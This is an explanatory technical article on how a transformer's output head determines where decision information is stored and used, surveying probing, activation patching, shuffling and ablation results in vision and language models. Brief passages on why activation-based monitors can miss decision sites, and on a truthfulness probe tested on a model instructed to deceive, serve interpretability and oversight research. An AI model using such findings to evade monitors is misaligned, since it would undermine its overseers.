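# How the design of a model's output head determines where decision-relevant information is stored and used

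## Output heads, tokens, and the difference between stored and used information

An output head, or readout, is the last part of a neural network. It turns some of the network's internal activations into an answer, such as a class label, the next word or a score. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models and many image models, the activations form a grid, with one vector for each piece of the input at each layer. The head takes its input from only part of that grid, usually from the top layer. The designer's choice of which part affects where a researcher should look for the model's decision. It matters equally for monitors, which are systems that check a model's activations or outputs for signs of harm or misbehaviour.

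Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, fine-tuned a standard 12-layer vision transformer on synthetic pictures of one to ten black shapes until it counted the shapes in every test picture correctly. The model's output head computes its answer from the class token (CLS), an extra vector that does not correspond to any part of the picture. Huang and Chang trained small classifiers to recover the count from this token at each layer, and by the middle layers these were right more than 90% of the time. They then took a picture with two objects and a copy with one object removed, and transplanted the class token from one run of the model into the other. Transplanting the token in the middle layers did not change the model's count. The count followed the transplanted token only in the final layers.

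The tokens for squares of the picture showed the reverse pattern. In the middle layers, classifiers recovered the total count poorly from an object's token. Yet when Huang and Chang copied such a token from the two-object run into the one-object run, the answer changed from one to two, even though the same object was at that spot in both pictures. In the final layers, classifiers recovered the count from the object tokens with over 90% accuracy, but copying those tokens did not change the answer. The pattern held across 20 pairs of pictures, all in one trained model.

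So a location inside a network can encode the answer without affecting the output, or affect the output while revealing little about the answer. The head's design determines only part of this. A head that reads one token forces the decision through that token at the end of the network, while a head that averages all the patches creates no such bottleneck. Training determines where else the information is stored and used.

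### From input to tokens

A transformer first cuts its input into tokens. For text, these are words or fragments of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Colosseum", which one Llama model splits into four tokens. For images, the scheme comes from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). Its vision transformer cuts the picture into equal squares, lists the pixel values of each square, and multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get a vector of fixed length, called the patch token. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels cut into squares of 32 by 32 gives 49 patch tokens. The class token goes in front of them, and every token gets an added vector that marks its position. The class token starts out identical for every picture, so any information it later holds about a particular picture has come from the patch tokens.

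Each layer then updates every token in two steps. Writing x for the vector at one position, and leaving out a normalisation step:

x′ = x + attention(x and the other positions)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position separately. Attention is the only step in which positions exchange information. Each position computes three vectors from its current state: a query, a key and a value. The model takes the dot product of position i's query and position j's key, scales the result, and converts the scores for all j into weights that sum to one. Position i then receives the weighted average of the values. Every position in a vision transformer can read from every other, while a mask in a typical language model restricts each position to itself and earlier ones.

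Both steps add to x rather than overwriting it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running sum at a position its residual stream, and treat it as a communication channel through which all layers pass information to later ones. Later layers don't have to use what an earlier layer writes, but it stays in the stream unless one of them actively deletes it. This is a plausible reason why leftover information is so easy to find.

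A site is a token position at a given layer. The read positions are the token positions whose final-layer activations the output head takes as input.

### What the head reads

The original vision transformer's output head reads only the class token. Average pooling (GAP) takes the plain mean of all patch tokens, (x₁ + … + x_N)/N. Attention pooling takes a weighted mean, with weights computed from learned queries. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) compares a single-query version with the plain mean. *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token* (2026) reports that SigLIP 2, an image model with no class token, uses multihead attention pooling, which computes several sets of weights in parallel. For models with a class token, the same paper uses a readout that concatenates the class token with the mean of the patch tokens, which doubles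 the length of the classifier's input. The DeiT model in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020) has a class token and a second token trained on another model's labels. Each token feeds its own linear classifier, and DeiT adds the two sets of class probabilities.

A language model applies its output head, the unembedding, at every position, so it makes a prediction after every token of the prompt. Only the prediction at the last position is used to choose the next token of the reply. As *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out, the causal mask also makes this the only position with access to the entire input.

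Designers have little reason to choose between image readouts on accuracy. Dosovitskiy and colleagues first got very poor results from average pooling, then traced the whole gap to the learning rate. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) found that the class token, average pooling and attention pooling worked about equally well. It argued against the class token because of memory. The chips in use pad the number of tokens to a multiple of 128, so adding a class token to 256 patches could increase memory use by up to 50%. A readout chosen for such practical reasons may still change where in the model the decision is made.

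### Decodable and causally used

Information is decodable at a site when a separately trained classifier, called a probe, can recover it from the activation there on inputs the probe was not trained on. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes this setup with two functions. The model f maps an input x to an output through an internal state f_l(x) at layer l. The probe g maps f_l(x) to some property z, which need not be what f predicts. Training g does not change f.

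This leaves open how powerful the classifier may be, and the answer matters a good deal. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use the example of intercepted messages in cipher. By Shannon's measure the messages contain the opponent's plans, since unlimited computation would reveal them; a reader without that computation learns next to nothing. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a family V of permitted predictors. The usable information that X carries about Y is the amount by which seeing X lowers the best prediction loss available within V:

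I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X)

Processing can never increase Shannon information, but it can increase the information that a limited decoder can extract, as decryption does. A network's layers do something similar. The count was already in the pixels of Huang and Chang's pictures, but a simple classifier could decode it only from later layers. In most of the literature, "decodable" means decodable by a linear classifier.

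A model causally uses the information at a site when changing that information changes the model's output. Whether information counts as used also depends on the specific change and the inputs tested.

A toy model shows that neither property implies the other. Its input is two patches, each black or white with equal chance, and its task is to classify whether the colours match. In layer 1, attention copies each patch's colour into a separate coordinate of the class token. In layer 2, the MLP compares these two coordinates and writes the answer into a third. In layer 3, attention copies the answer back into the patch tokens. The head then reads the third coordinate of the class token.

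After layer 3, a probe can recover the answer perfectly from the patch tokens, but changing them cannot affect the output because no later computation uses them. After layer 1, reversing either colour coordinate of the class token flips the output, yet a linear probe for the answer gets at most three of the four colour combinations right, since no straight line separates the two matching pairs from the two mismatched ones. Before layer 1, the first patch token holds one input to the decision, so changing its colour always flips the answer, but no classifier could predict the answer from that token alone better than chance.

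### Probes

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the linear probe and compared it to a thermometer. To use a probe, a researcher runs the frozen model on labelled inputs, records the activation h at one site, fits a classifier of the form softmax(Wh + b), and measures its accuracy on new inputs. This tests whether a simple classifier could predict the labels from the activation at that site.

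In ResNet-50, an older image network, Alain and Bengio found that the error of linear probes fell almost continuously, from 99% on the raw input to 31% at the last block. In their explanation, the model's head is a linear classifier, so training directly pushes the last layer to make the classes linearly separable, and any separability in earlier layers is a by-product.

Probe accuracy means little without a baseline. On a small network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio saw probe error drop from 8% to 2% across untrained layers with random weights. Belinkov describes a control from Hewitt and Liang that exposes probes that merely memorise. It trains the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracts that accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. Even when a probe passes this control, the result doesn't show whether the model uses the information, because the measurement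 doesn't involve the model's own task.

### Activation patching

Patching tests whether a model uses stored information by copying an activation from one run into another. It takes three runs. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the source prompt is about the Eiffel Tower and leads to "Paris", and the target prompt is about the Colosseum and leads to "Rome". The third run repeats the target prompt, but the researcher overwrites the activation at one site with the one saved from the source run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the saved activation carried what distinguishes the two prompts, in a form that later layers use. When Lincroft and colleagues patched in the layer-20 activation at "Tower", the model answered "Paris", even though passing that activation straight through the model's unembedding ranks "France" first and "Paris" third.

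*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains why the direction of the transplant matters. Moving an activation from a clean run into a corrupted one (denoising) tests whether the site is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Moving a corrupted activation into a clean run (noising) tests whether the site is necessary to maintain it. If the output needs both A and B, restoring A alone doesn't restore the output, because B is still corrupted, so denoising misses A while noising finds it. If either A or B is enough, corrupting A alone doesn't change the output, so noising misses A while denoising finds it. The second case occurs in real language models. When a researcher disables one attention head, some others take over, and in one study they made up about 70% of the lost effect.

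A null result from a single patch is therefore weak evidence that a site is unused. Huang and Chang's result for the class token is stronger, because patching in either direction had no effect in the middle layers. This rules out both simple arrangements above, though neither test would detect a majority vote among three sites. They tentatively suggest that attention keeps writing new count information from the patch tokens into the class token, which reduces the influence of what it held before.

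Patching also detects only what differs between the two inputs. A component that handles "the answer is a city" does the same thing for both landmarks, so patching will not detect it.

### Shuffling and ablation

Shuffling applies the transplant to many inputs at once. *Lab Note* (2026) runs 128 images together, stops at a chosen layer, and randomly reassigns their class tokens, so that nearly every image continues with another image's class token. Each token is still one that the model produced, but it is no longer linked to the correct label. The drop in accuracy shows how much the model depends on image-specific information in the class token at that layer. In five vision transformers, accuracy held up unless the tokens were shuffled in the last layers. Shuffling is a form of noising and has the same limitation, since accuracy does not fall if the patch tokens hold the same information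 and can supply it again.

Ablation tests whether the model needs anything specific from the site, and it requires no second input. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the mean slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning inside a network and a vector of zeros can be unlike any activation the later layers received in training. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, note that practice varies widely and that researchers have not agreed on a best method.

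A researcher can also test information more precisely by removing a single direction or feature from the activation instead of replacing the whole vector. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, did this in two-layer models that predict closing brackets. In the harder versions of the task, probes could estimate how deeply the brackets were nested, with a correlation of about 0.67, but removing the nesting directions did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the one attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a random link. However, when Sharma and colleagues intervened on the queries and keys of the second layer, they found that the nesting directions did help compute where attention goes, so a finding that information is unused applies only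 to the intervention tested.

The gap between stored and used information also appears in larger models. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in Chameleon-7B, which handles both images and text, a probe performs at its ceiling in every layer, but interventions have an effect mainly around layer 5.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found a difference between stored and used information at a single site, the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer. They examined a truthfulness probe at layer 20 of the language model Gemma-2-9B, which answered "True" or "False" under instructions to deceive. They split the activation there into about 16,000 features and ranked them twice, by their weight in the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two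 top-100 lists had 12 features in common. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed the probe's score far more but flipped 6% of the answers, compared with 1% for random features.

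## What the choice of head fixes by construction

In Huang and Chang's counting model, the head reads only the class token, so copying an object's token after the last layer could not have changed the count, regardless of training. Copying it a few layers earlier also had no effect, but that result depends on what this particular model learned. Distinguishing the two kinds of result takes some algebra, because each type of head imposes its own constraints on every model that uses it.

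### A single read position

Write h_i for the activation at position i after the last layer, and h_c for the class token's. A head that reads the class token computes

logits = W h_c + b

where a logit is the raw score for one class, before the model converts scores into probabilities. No other h_i appears in the formula. Replacing the activation at any other position after the last layer must therefore leave the answer exactly as it was, and a researcher who sees an effect there has found a bug in the code. The same holds for a language model's next-word prediction, with the last position in place of the class token.

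One layer earlier, the other positions matter again, but only through a single step. Yu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *InfoFlow*, write out the last layer of a class-token model. For one attention head, and again without normalisation, it is the two-step update given earlier, with the attention term written out:

x′_c = x_c + Σ_i π_i v_i

h_c = x′_c + MLP(x′_c)

Here x_c is the class token as it enters the last layer, v_i is the value from position i, and π_i is the attention weight on that position, which depends on the class token's query and position i's key. A patch token can influence the answer through its value, which changes what the class token receives, or through its key, which changes how much of that value the class token receives. The last layer also computes a new activation for the patch token, but no later step uses it.

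If only patch i's value changes, by Δv, the class token's sum changes by π_i Δv, where π_i is the class token's attention weight on that patch. A patch with a weight of 0.01 therefore has little influence on the sum, however much information it holds. This limit is looser in earlier layers, where a patch can pass its information to another patch that the class token attends to.

### Average pooling

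With average pooling and a linear head, every final patch token enters the answer:

logits = W · (1/N) Σ_i h_i + b = (1/N) Σ_i (W h_i + b)

The right-hand side applies the head to each patch separately and averages the results. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) uses this equality to get from an ordinary classifier a map of which class each part of the image supports.

The equality also implies that changing a single h_i by Δh changes the logits by only W Δh / N. A 224 by 224 pixel image cut into 16 by 16 pixel patches gives N = 196. If a change to a class token would raise one logit by 4.9, the same change to one of the 196 averaged patch tokens, with the same head weights, would raise it by 4.9/196, or 0.025. If another class leads by 2 logits, closing the gap would require making that change at 80 patches.

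Patching one site at a time therefore understates the sites' combined effect when a decision depends on many of them. A researcher who patches each of the 196 final patch tokens separately finds effects of 0.025, and may dismiss them as noise and conclude that the tokens don't matter. Patching all of them together moves the logit by 4.9. With a linear head, the individual effects add up exactly, so the researcher can sum them or patch whole regions. Ranking two models by their largest single-site effect would make an averaging model appear to have no decision site, purely because its head divides by N.

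*Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* extends the argument to an object that covers M patches. Changing the object moves the average by about M/N times the mean change in the object's tokens, so any measure based on squared distance is multiplied by (M/N)².

This limit applies only after the last layer. Before that, attention can copy one patch's information into many others, and the average then counts it many times. Karjauv's data suggest that this happens often. In two image transformers with average pooling, Swin and MaxViT, the head assigned the correct class to at least one spot outside the object's bounding box in about 90% of ImageNet pictures. When Karjauv covered the object, the figure fell to 36% and 38%, which means that much of the evidence in the background had come from the object. Patching an object's token in a middle layer could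 therefore have a far larger effect than the 1/N limit allows after the last layer.

Layer normalisation rescales a vector so that its entries have a standard deviation of one, and its effect on the logits depends on where the model applies it. If the model normalises each token before averaging, the logits are still an average of per-token scores, but every token enters at the same scale. Doubling the length of a token's vector then has no effect, whereas without normalisation it would double that token's contribution.

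If the model averages first and normalises afterwards, the effect of one token depends on all the others. Suppose there are 196 tokens whose entries have a standard deviation of one. If the tokens are identical, their mean is the same as each token and normalising leaves it unchanged, so the 4.9-logit change to one token still moves the output by 0.025 logits. If the tokens are statistically independent, they largely cancel, and the entries of the mean have a standard deviation of 1/√196, or 1/14. Normalisation then scales the mean up by 14, and the same change moves the output by about 0.35 logits. The effects of individual tokens also no longer add up exactly, and Karjauv's equality fails because it requires everything after the average to be linear.

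### Attention pooling

Attention pooling replaces the equal shares with computed ones. In the single-query version in *Foveated Probes*, s_i is a token's score, α_i its weight, and z the vector that the head receives:

s_i = LN(h_i) · q / √d

α_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

z = Σ_i α_i h_i

LN is layer normalisation, d is the length of the vectors, and q is a learned query, the same for every picture. If the weights stay fixed, a change Δh at one token moves z by α_i Δh. A patch with half the weight passes on 2.45 of the 4.9 logits, and a patch with an equal share passes on 0.025, as under plain averaging. The change can also alter the token's score, and therefore the weights. *CODI* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) derives the size of this second effect for attention in general. In the notation here, z moves by α_i (h_i − z) per unit change in score, so the effect is largest for a heavily weighted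 token that differs from the rest.

A query of zero gives every token the same weight, which is average pooling. A query that scores one token far above the others nearly selects that token alone. *Scaling Vision Transformers* adopted attention pooling partly because it was the most expressive of the three readouts it compared. The weights depend on the learned query and the image, so the architecture alone doesn't determine how concentrated the decision will be.

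Reading a class token is nearly the same operation as attention pooling. *Robust Noise Attenuation via Adaptive Pooling of Transformer Outputs* (2025) notes that, ignoring the final MLP, class-token readout differs from the paper's own attention-based pooling only in the choice of query. The last layer of a class-token model is, in effect, an attention-pooling head whose query already contains information about the image from earlier layers. Researchers comparing the two designs should therefore match the patch tokens that enter the last layer of the class-token model with the final patch tokens of the attention-pooling model.

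### Where the training signal goes

Training works backward from the output to compute a gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each activation. The gradient is zero wherever a patch cannot change the answer. *All Tokens Matter* (2021) writes the usual vision transformer loss as a comparison between the class token's prediction and the label, with no term for the patches. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) conclude in *The Explainability Illusion* that the final patch tokens receive no gradient, while those one layer earlier do, because the class token attends to them.

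Dai and colleagues work out how much gradient each of those earlier tokens receives. If g is the gradient at the class token's attention output, the gradient at the value from patch i is π_i g, where π_i is the class token's attention weight on that patch. Most of the training signal therefore goes to the patches that the class token attends to. Average pooling without per-token normalisation sends every final patch token the same gradient, 1/N of the gradient at the average, where N is the number of patches.

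The formula covers only one path through the network, but it describes a real model well. In a self-supervised vision transformer, Dai and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.925 between the class token's attention to a patch and the size of the patch's gradient from the class-token loss. They also prove that, under simplified conditions, patches that help the prediction receive a growing share of attention as training continues. When they trained a linear head to label every pixel, its errors were most frequent on patches that received little attention. This fits the theory, though those patches may just be harder to label.

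The output at a position that receives no gradient can still change during training, because a transformer applies the same weights at every position. Schaffer and colleagues tested this by applying the classification head to individual patch tokens. For each model, they measured the share of images in which patches on the object scored higher for the correct class than patches in the background. This share was high in some models, low in others, and intermediate in a few. Every model whose final patch tokens do not enter the loss was in the same category (high, low or intermediate) at the last layer as at the layer before.

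Kim, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn*, separated the two routes experimentally. They trained an image encoder on robot recordings, using extra tokens that gathered information from the image patches to predict how the scene's features would change. In one version, the extra tokens and the patches had separate weights, so blocking the gradient from the extra tokens left the patch side untrained. A linear probe on the patches still predicted the robot's next actions with an R² of 0.34, since even random layers preserve much of their input. When the two sides shared weights, the probe reached 0.58 whether or not the gradient was blocked, so sharing weights was enough to train the patch side for this purpose.

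### Where a loss applies and what the head reads

A model can have a training loss at positions that its head does not read. Language models are trained with a loss at every text position, but when generating text they choose the next word from the last position. Self-supervised vision transformers such as the one Dai and colleagues studied combine a loss on the class token with a loss on masked patches. Their method, CODI, replaces 10% of each masked patch's training target with the class token's target. This adds a signal about the whole image that does not depend on how much attention the patch receives.

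*Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies a loss to patch tokens in the last layer of vision-language models. The gradient pushes a patch's activation directly towards the output vector for the correct word. According to the paper's analysis, ordinary next-word training gives most image tokens only a weak signal.

Kim and colleagues moved the loss from the extra tokens to the patches while keeping the type of prediction target the same. On scenes with unfamiliar object positions, the R² for predicting the robot's next actions from the patches rose from −0.03 to 0.61. This change also altered the forward computation, so they ran another comparison in which only the backward pass differed. In that comparison, sending the gradient to the wrong patches cut the effective number of dimensions in the patch activations from 117 to 4.

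In tests on full robot policies, a separate component generated the actions, and the prediction added only an extra training loss. With objects moved from their usual places, the policies succeeded in about 61% of trials when the extra loss was on the patches, 46% when it was on special tokens, and 49% without it. The positions that the action component reads do not alone explain this difference.

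### Jointly trained heads and heads added afterwards

When a head is trained together with the model, its gradient reaches the layers below and can change what information their activations hold. A head fitted to a frozen model, as every probe is, sends no gradient into those layers. The activations are therefore the same whichever head is used, and the head can only select among them.

*Foveated Probes* shows how much selection alone can achieve. Each readout had to name the colour and shape of one small target among 10 to 50 distractors, using the same frozen image model, SigLIP. The paper scores readouts on pairs of pictures that differ in the target's colour or shape, and a readout must get both right, so guesses rarely succeed. Average pooling and the model's own summary vector reached at most 3.5%, near the chance level of 2.8%. A learned attention-pooling readout reached 93.5%, and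 one given the target's location reached 99.3%. Someone who tested only average pooling would have wrongly concluded that the model doesn't represent the target.

The choice of readout made little difference for DINOv2, a self-supervised vision transformer. Its official classification head, added after training, reads both the class token and the mean of the patches. When Schaffer and colleagues fitted new heads to the class token alone, accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. The class token therefore seems to already hold most of the information that the patch average offers for ordinary classification.

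Joint training lets the head influence the sites but does not determine their contents. Schaffer and colleagues prove this with a one-layer attention model that classifies an object hidden among background noise. They construct a family of weight settings, indexed by a number α, that all compute the optimal answer from the class token and produce identical logits. When α is positive, the patch on the object scores higher for the correct class than the background does, on average. When α is −1 or below, it scores lower, and the difference vanishes as α grows very large in either direction. Every setting has the same loss, so the loss does not distinguish between these arrangements.

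Trained models differ in this way. In ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, object patches outscored the background in 98.4% of pictures, but in DeiT-S/16 they did so in 1.4%. Both models have class-token heads and classify about 91% of the pictures correctly. The theorem doesn't explain why object patches outscore the background in one model and not in another, but it shows that the head alone can't explain the difference.

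### Pooling and expressive power

*Pool Me Wisely* (Ennadir, Zólyomi and colleagues, 2025) derives an upper bound on the probability that two inputs within a distance ε of each other produce pooled outputs more than σ apart. For n tokens, the bound scales as 1/√n for average pooling, 1 for a single token, √n for the sum, and √min(n, d) for the maximum, where d is again the length of the vectors.

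The 1/√n is consistent with the 1/N derived above because the two describe different changes. If a change of total size ε is spread evenly over n tokens, each token moves by ε/√n, and so does their average when all move in the same direction. If the whole change falls on one token, the average moves by ε/n, so averaging dampens this isolated change √n times as much as the widespread one.

These results put an upper limit on a model's sensitivity but don't predict its actual value. The analysis covers one layer, and in deeper models the bounds multiply, which probably makes them loose. The accompanying experiments used frozen models. On a small vision transformer, the class token was better than averaging at telling bird species apart (77% against 71%) but worse at recognising scenes (55% against 57%). With GPT-2, averaging was better than the last token at classifying banking queries (86%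 against 46%) but worse at next-word prediction (39% against 85%). The paper attributes this pattern to whether a task needs local detail or global context. A simpler explanation for the next-word result is that GPT-2's original training had already placed that information at the last position.

Yu and colleagues study how much information a class token can collect by tracking which input positions each token contains information about after each layer. The class token starts with no information about the input, and by the last layer it must have information from every position on which the answer depends. They prove that softmax attention can efficiently retrieve only the token with the highest score. They also estimate that the resources needed to pack several tokens into one vector and recover them grow exponentially with the number of tokens.

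Adding a layer can greatly reduce the number of parameters needed. One of the paper's examples is finding the smallest dot product between any two tokens. In a two-layer model, the first layer computes each token's smallest dot product with any other token, and the second layer takes the minimum of these at the class token. A one-layer model needs a number of parameters that grows exponentially with the length of the input. So even when the head reads a single position, an efficient model can do the first of these two steps at the other positions.

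The table lists what each readout implies regardless of what the model has learned. A head that combines several sources follows the rule for each one.

| Readout | Replacing one activation after the last layer | Replacing one activation a layer earlier | Direct training signal after the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | Full effect at the class token, none at any patch | A patch acts only through the key and value that the class token attends to | Class token only, unless patches have their own loss |
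| Last text position | Full effect at that position, none at the others | An earlier position acts only through its key and value | Every position with a loss |
| Average pooling, linear head | 1/N of the token's own effect; single effects add up | Can exceed 1/N, because attention can spread the change | Equal at every patch |
| Average pooling, then normalisation | More than 1/N where tokens partly cancel; effects don't add up exactly | Can exceed the effect after the last layer, for the same reason | Equal at every patch |
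| Attention pooling | Scales with the token's weight, and may shift the weights | Depends on how attention spreads the change and on the pooling weights | Scales with the token's weight |

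## Vision models that read a class token

If a model's head reads only the class token, swapping the class tokens of two images changes nothing before the first layer and must swap the model's answers after the last. Training determines where between these points the token becomes decisive. In the models researchers have tested, this happens late, well after a probe can recover the answer from the token.

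### Shuffled class tokens in pretrained models

*Lab Note* reports the broadest test, the shuffling experiment, which covers five pretrained models on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. ViT-B/16 learned from labelled pictures, and DeiT from the predictions of an older type of network. BEiT first learned to fill in masked patches, DINOv2 learned without labels, and CLIP learned to match pictures with captions. Some of the models' heads combine the class token with another source, and the CLIP classifier in this test reads only the patches. ViT-B/16 is the clearest case here because its head reads only the class token.

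The researcher also fitted a linear probe to the class token at each layer. Probe accuracy rose gradually across layers in all five models, but shuffling lowered the models' own accuracy only in the last layers. Shuffling at the last layer reduced model accuracy to chance in every model whose head reads the class token, once the researcher had switched off the second source in DeiT and DINOv2. The researcher concluded that these models don't use the label information in the early class token. On this view, most of a model's layers build patch tokens that separate the classes well, whichever class token accompanies them.

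A flat accuracy curve in the early layers is not enough to support this conclusion, because a model that accumulates its answer evenly can also produce one. Suppose each of 12 layers adds one unit of evidence for the right label to the class token, in the form that the head reads. If the shuffle comes after layer 4, the token holds four units for another picture's label and then gains eight for the right one, so the model still classifies the picture correctly. If the shuffle comes after layer 9, the token ends with nine units for the wrong label and only three for the right one. Only accuracy that survives shuffles well past the midpoint is evidence against even accumulation, and ViT-B/16's accuracy does survive them.

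The form of the information also changes across layers. Probes fitted to each layer did much better on the class token at earlier layers than the final layer's classifier did. At layer 5, that classifier ranked the correct label first for only about 10% of pictures, but typically placed it in the top 5% of labels. Swapping in another picture's class token at that depth may therefore do little harm partly because the head can't yet decode the information in it.

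The same researcher also measured how quickly label information returns to the class token after a shuffle, using ViT-B/16 on a smaller, 200-class version of ImageNet and probes fitted on runs without shuffling. Probe accuracy dropped close to chance at the shuffled layer. Probes in the earliest and latest layers lost little accuracy even when the shuffle came just one layer before. The middle layers were more sensitive, and shuffles further back also lowered their accuracy. The class token in the middle of the network therefore builds on information it already held, so "never used" is too strong a description of the early information, even though the model can still reach its final answer without it.

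A second experiment tested what a single layer can extract from the patches. For each of the last four layers of DINOv2, the researcher replaced the class token with one drawn at random from a learned distribution, ran that layer, and trained a small network to predict the label from the result. The random token contains nothing about the picture, so any label information must come from the patches in one attention step. Random tokens gave substantially higher accuracy than the model's own class token in the earlier layers, but the model's own token was as good or better in the last two.

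This is probably because a class token determines a query, and therefore which patches receive attention. Training fitted the random tokens' distribution to reading out the label immediately. The model's own class token at that depth still has to pass through more layers, so its query may serve an intermediate step. The researcher also suggests that these internal tokens help the computation rather than accumulate the answer. The comparison favours the random tokens, because only their distribution was trained for this readout.

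A third version kept the model's own class token and added the random token alongside it, so the random token could use both the class token and the patches. Accuracy was almost identical, so the patches apparently held all the label information that the class token did.

Both sets of experiments come from informal notes by one researcher, who describes the later results as preliminary. The training settings were not tuned, and the choice of starting weights for the readout affected the results, improving them in the earlier layers but worsening them for the model's own class token in the last layer.

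### A model that counts

Huang and Chang tested individual tokens instead of whole batches, on a task whose answer depends on several parts of the picture. They took a ViT-B/32 already trained to classify photographs, fine-tuned it to count objects in 750 synthetic pictures, and tested it on another 250. Each object is a square that fills one patch or a rectangle that fills three. No patch is partly filled, so each token belongs either to an object or to the background.

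Their main example is a picture with a square, A, and a rectangle, B, together with a copy that lacks B. They ran six patching experiments on this pair and measured the difference between the logits for "two" and "one".

| Activation copied | Source run | Target run | Layers where the count followed the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object B | Two objects | One object | Early |
| Empty patches where B would be | One object | Two objects | Early |
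| Object A | Two objects | One object | Middle |
| Object A | One object | Two objects | Middle |
| Class token | Two objects | One object | Final |
| Class token | One object | Two objects | Final |

The architecture determines the results at both ends of this progression. Before the first layer, copying B's tokens into the one-object run recreates the two-object picture exactly, so the count must change. Object A's token and the class token are identical in the two runs at that point, so copying them has no effect. After the last layer, only copying the class token can change the count.

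Training determines everything in between. Object A's token began to influence the count in the middle layers, so attention had by then brought it information about the rest of the picture. It lost this influence before the last layer, although the class token could still have attended to it. The count was decodable from the class token well before that token began to determine the answer, and this delay is learned. The high decodability of the count from the object tokens at the end is also learned, since the head does not require those tokens to hold the count.

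Larger pictures show what the middle-layer object tokens contribute. One had a rectangle and three squares, and its corrupted copy had only the rectangle. Copying the rectangle's activation into the corrupted run raised the count from one to two in layers 7 to 9 of the 12, and had no effect in layers 10 to 12. Copying the activations of the rectangle and one square gave a count of three in layers 7 and 8, two in layer 9 and one in later layers. Copying the activations of the rectangle and any two squares never gave a count of four.

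The tokens moved the count towards the source picture's count, but did not carry the total. This fits the probes' poor performance on these tokens and suggests that each token holds a partial result that later layers combine with others. A monitor that searched only for tokens encoding the final count would miss them. However, counting shapes on a grid is an unusual task, and recognising a dog in a photograph may depend less on combining evidence across patches.

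### Label information in the patches

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) gave early evidence in *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?* that patch tokens can supply the answer as late as the last layer. They ran the patches through the first 11 of a ViT-B/16's 12 layers without the class token. They ran the class token through those layers without any patches, so it was the same for every image, and combined the two only for the last layer. The model still classified 78.61% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 84.20% normally.

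One layer is therefore enough for an uninformed class token to collect most of the information the head uses. The intervention also left the patches without a token they had attended to throughout training, which could account for some of the remaining 5.6-point gap. The gap therefore doesn't isolate the effect of what the class token normally gathers earlier.

Ghiasi and colleagues then applied the classification head to one final patch token at a time, without retraining the head. Accuracy averaged 75.75% across patch positions and reached 80.16% at the best one. They interpret the last layer as learned pooling that spreads information about the whole image to every token. Weights shared across positions would explain why the patch tokens receive this information too. Even the best patch position is four points less accurate than the class token, so the two kinds of token aren't interchangeable.

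Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, extended this approach to all layers. They multiplied each token's activation by the head's weight matrix E, which has one row per class, and noted where the correct class ranked among the resulting scores:

identifiability = 1 − (position of the correct class) / (number of classes)

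The position counts from zero, so a score of 1 means the correct class came first. Unlike a probe, this method needs no further training and detects only information in the form that the head reads. In all seven models, the average score rose through the layers for both kinds of token.

In the last layer, the share of patch tokens with a perfect score was 60.73% in ViT-B/32, 67.04% in ViT-B/16 and 72.58% in the larger ViT-L/16. The lowest share, 52.09%, was in a model trained with average pooling, the only one of the seven whose head reads the patches. A high share therefore does not show that the head uses these tokens. Averaging may even reduce the need for a high share, since the mean can favour the correct class when many individual tokens do not.

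Vilas and colleagues cut attention links in ViT-B/32 to find out where the patches get this information. When they blocked attention between patches, the share of perfect scores fell from 60.73% to 0.12%. Blocking attention between the patches and the class token left the share unchanged. So the label information in late patch tokens comes from attention among the patches, rather than being copied from the class token.

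Background tokens get only part of their class information from the object. After Vilas and colleagues removed the object's tokens from the input, the correct class still ranked first for 38.68% of background tokens, down from 56.24%. Removing the background lowered the figure for object tokens from 71.91% to 44.70%. The class "aeroplane" can thus rank first for a patch of sky because attention has brought the patch information from the aeroplane, or because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky.

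How well the class can be decoded from a patch is also a poor guide to how much that patch matters. Vilas and colleagues trained a probe for each position and layer of ViT-B/32, ranked the tokens by how well the probes identified the class, and removed tokens in that order. The ranking did not significantly predict the effect on the model's accuracy. They also ranked tokens by how much the prediction would improve if the class token attended to them more. When they removed the lowest-ranked tokens first, they could remove up to 60% of the tokens without lowering accuracy.

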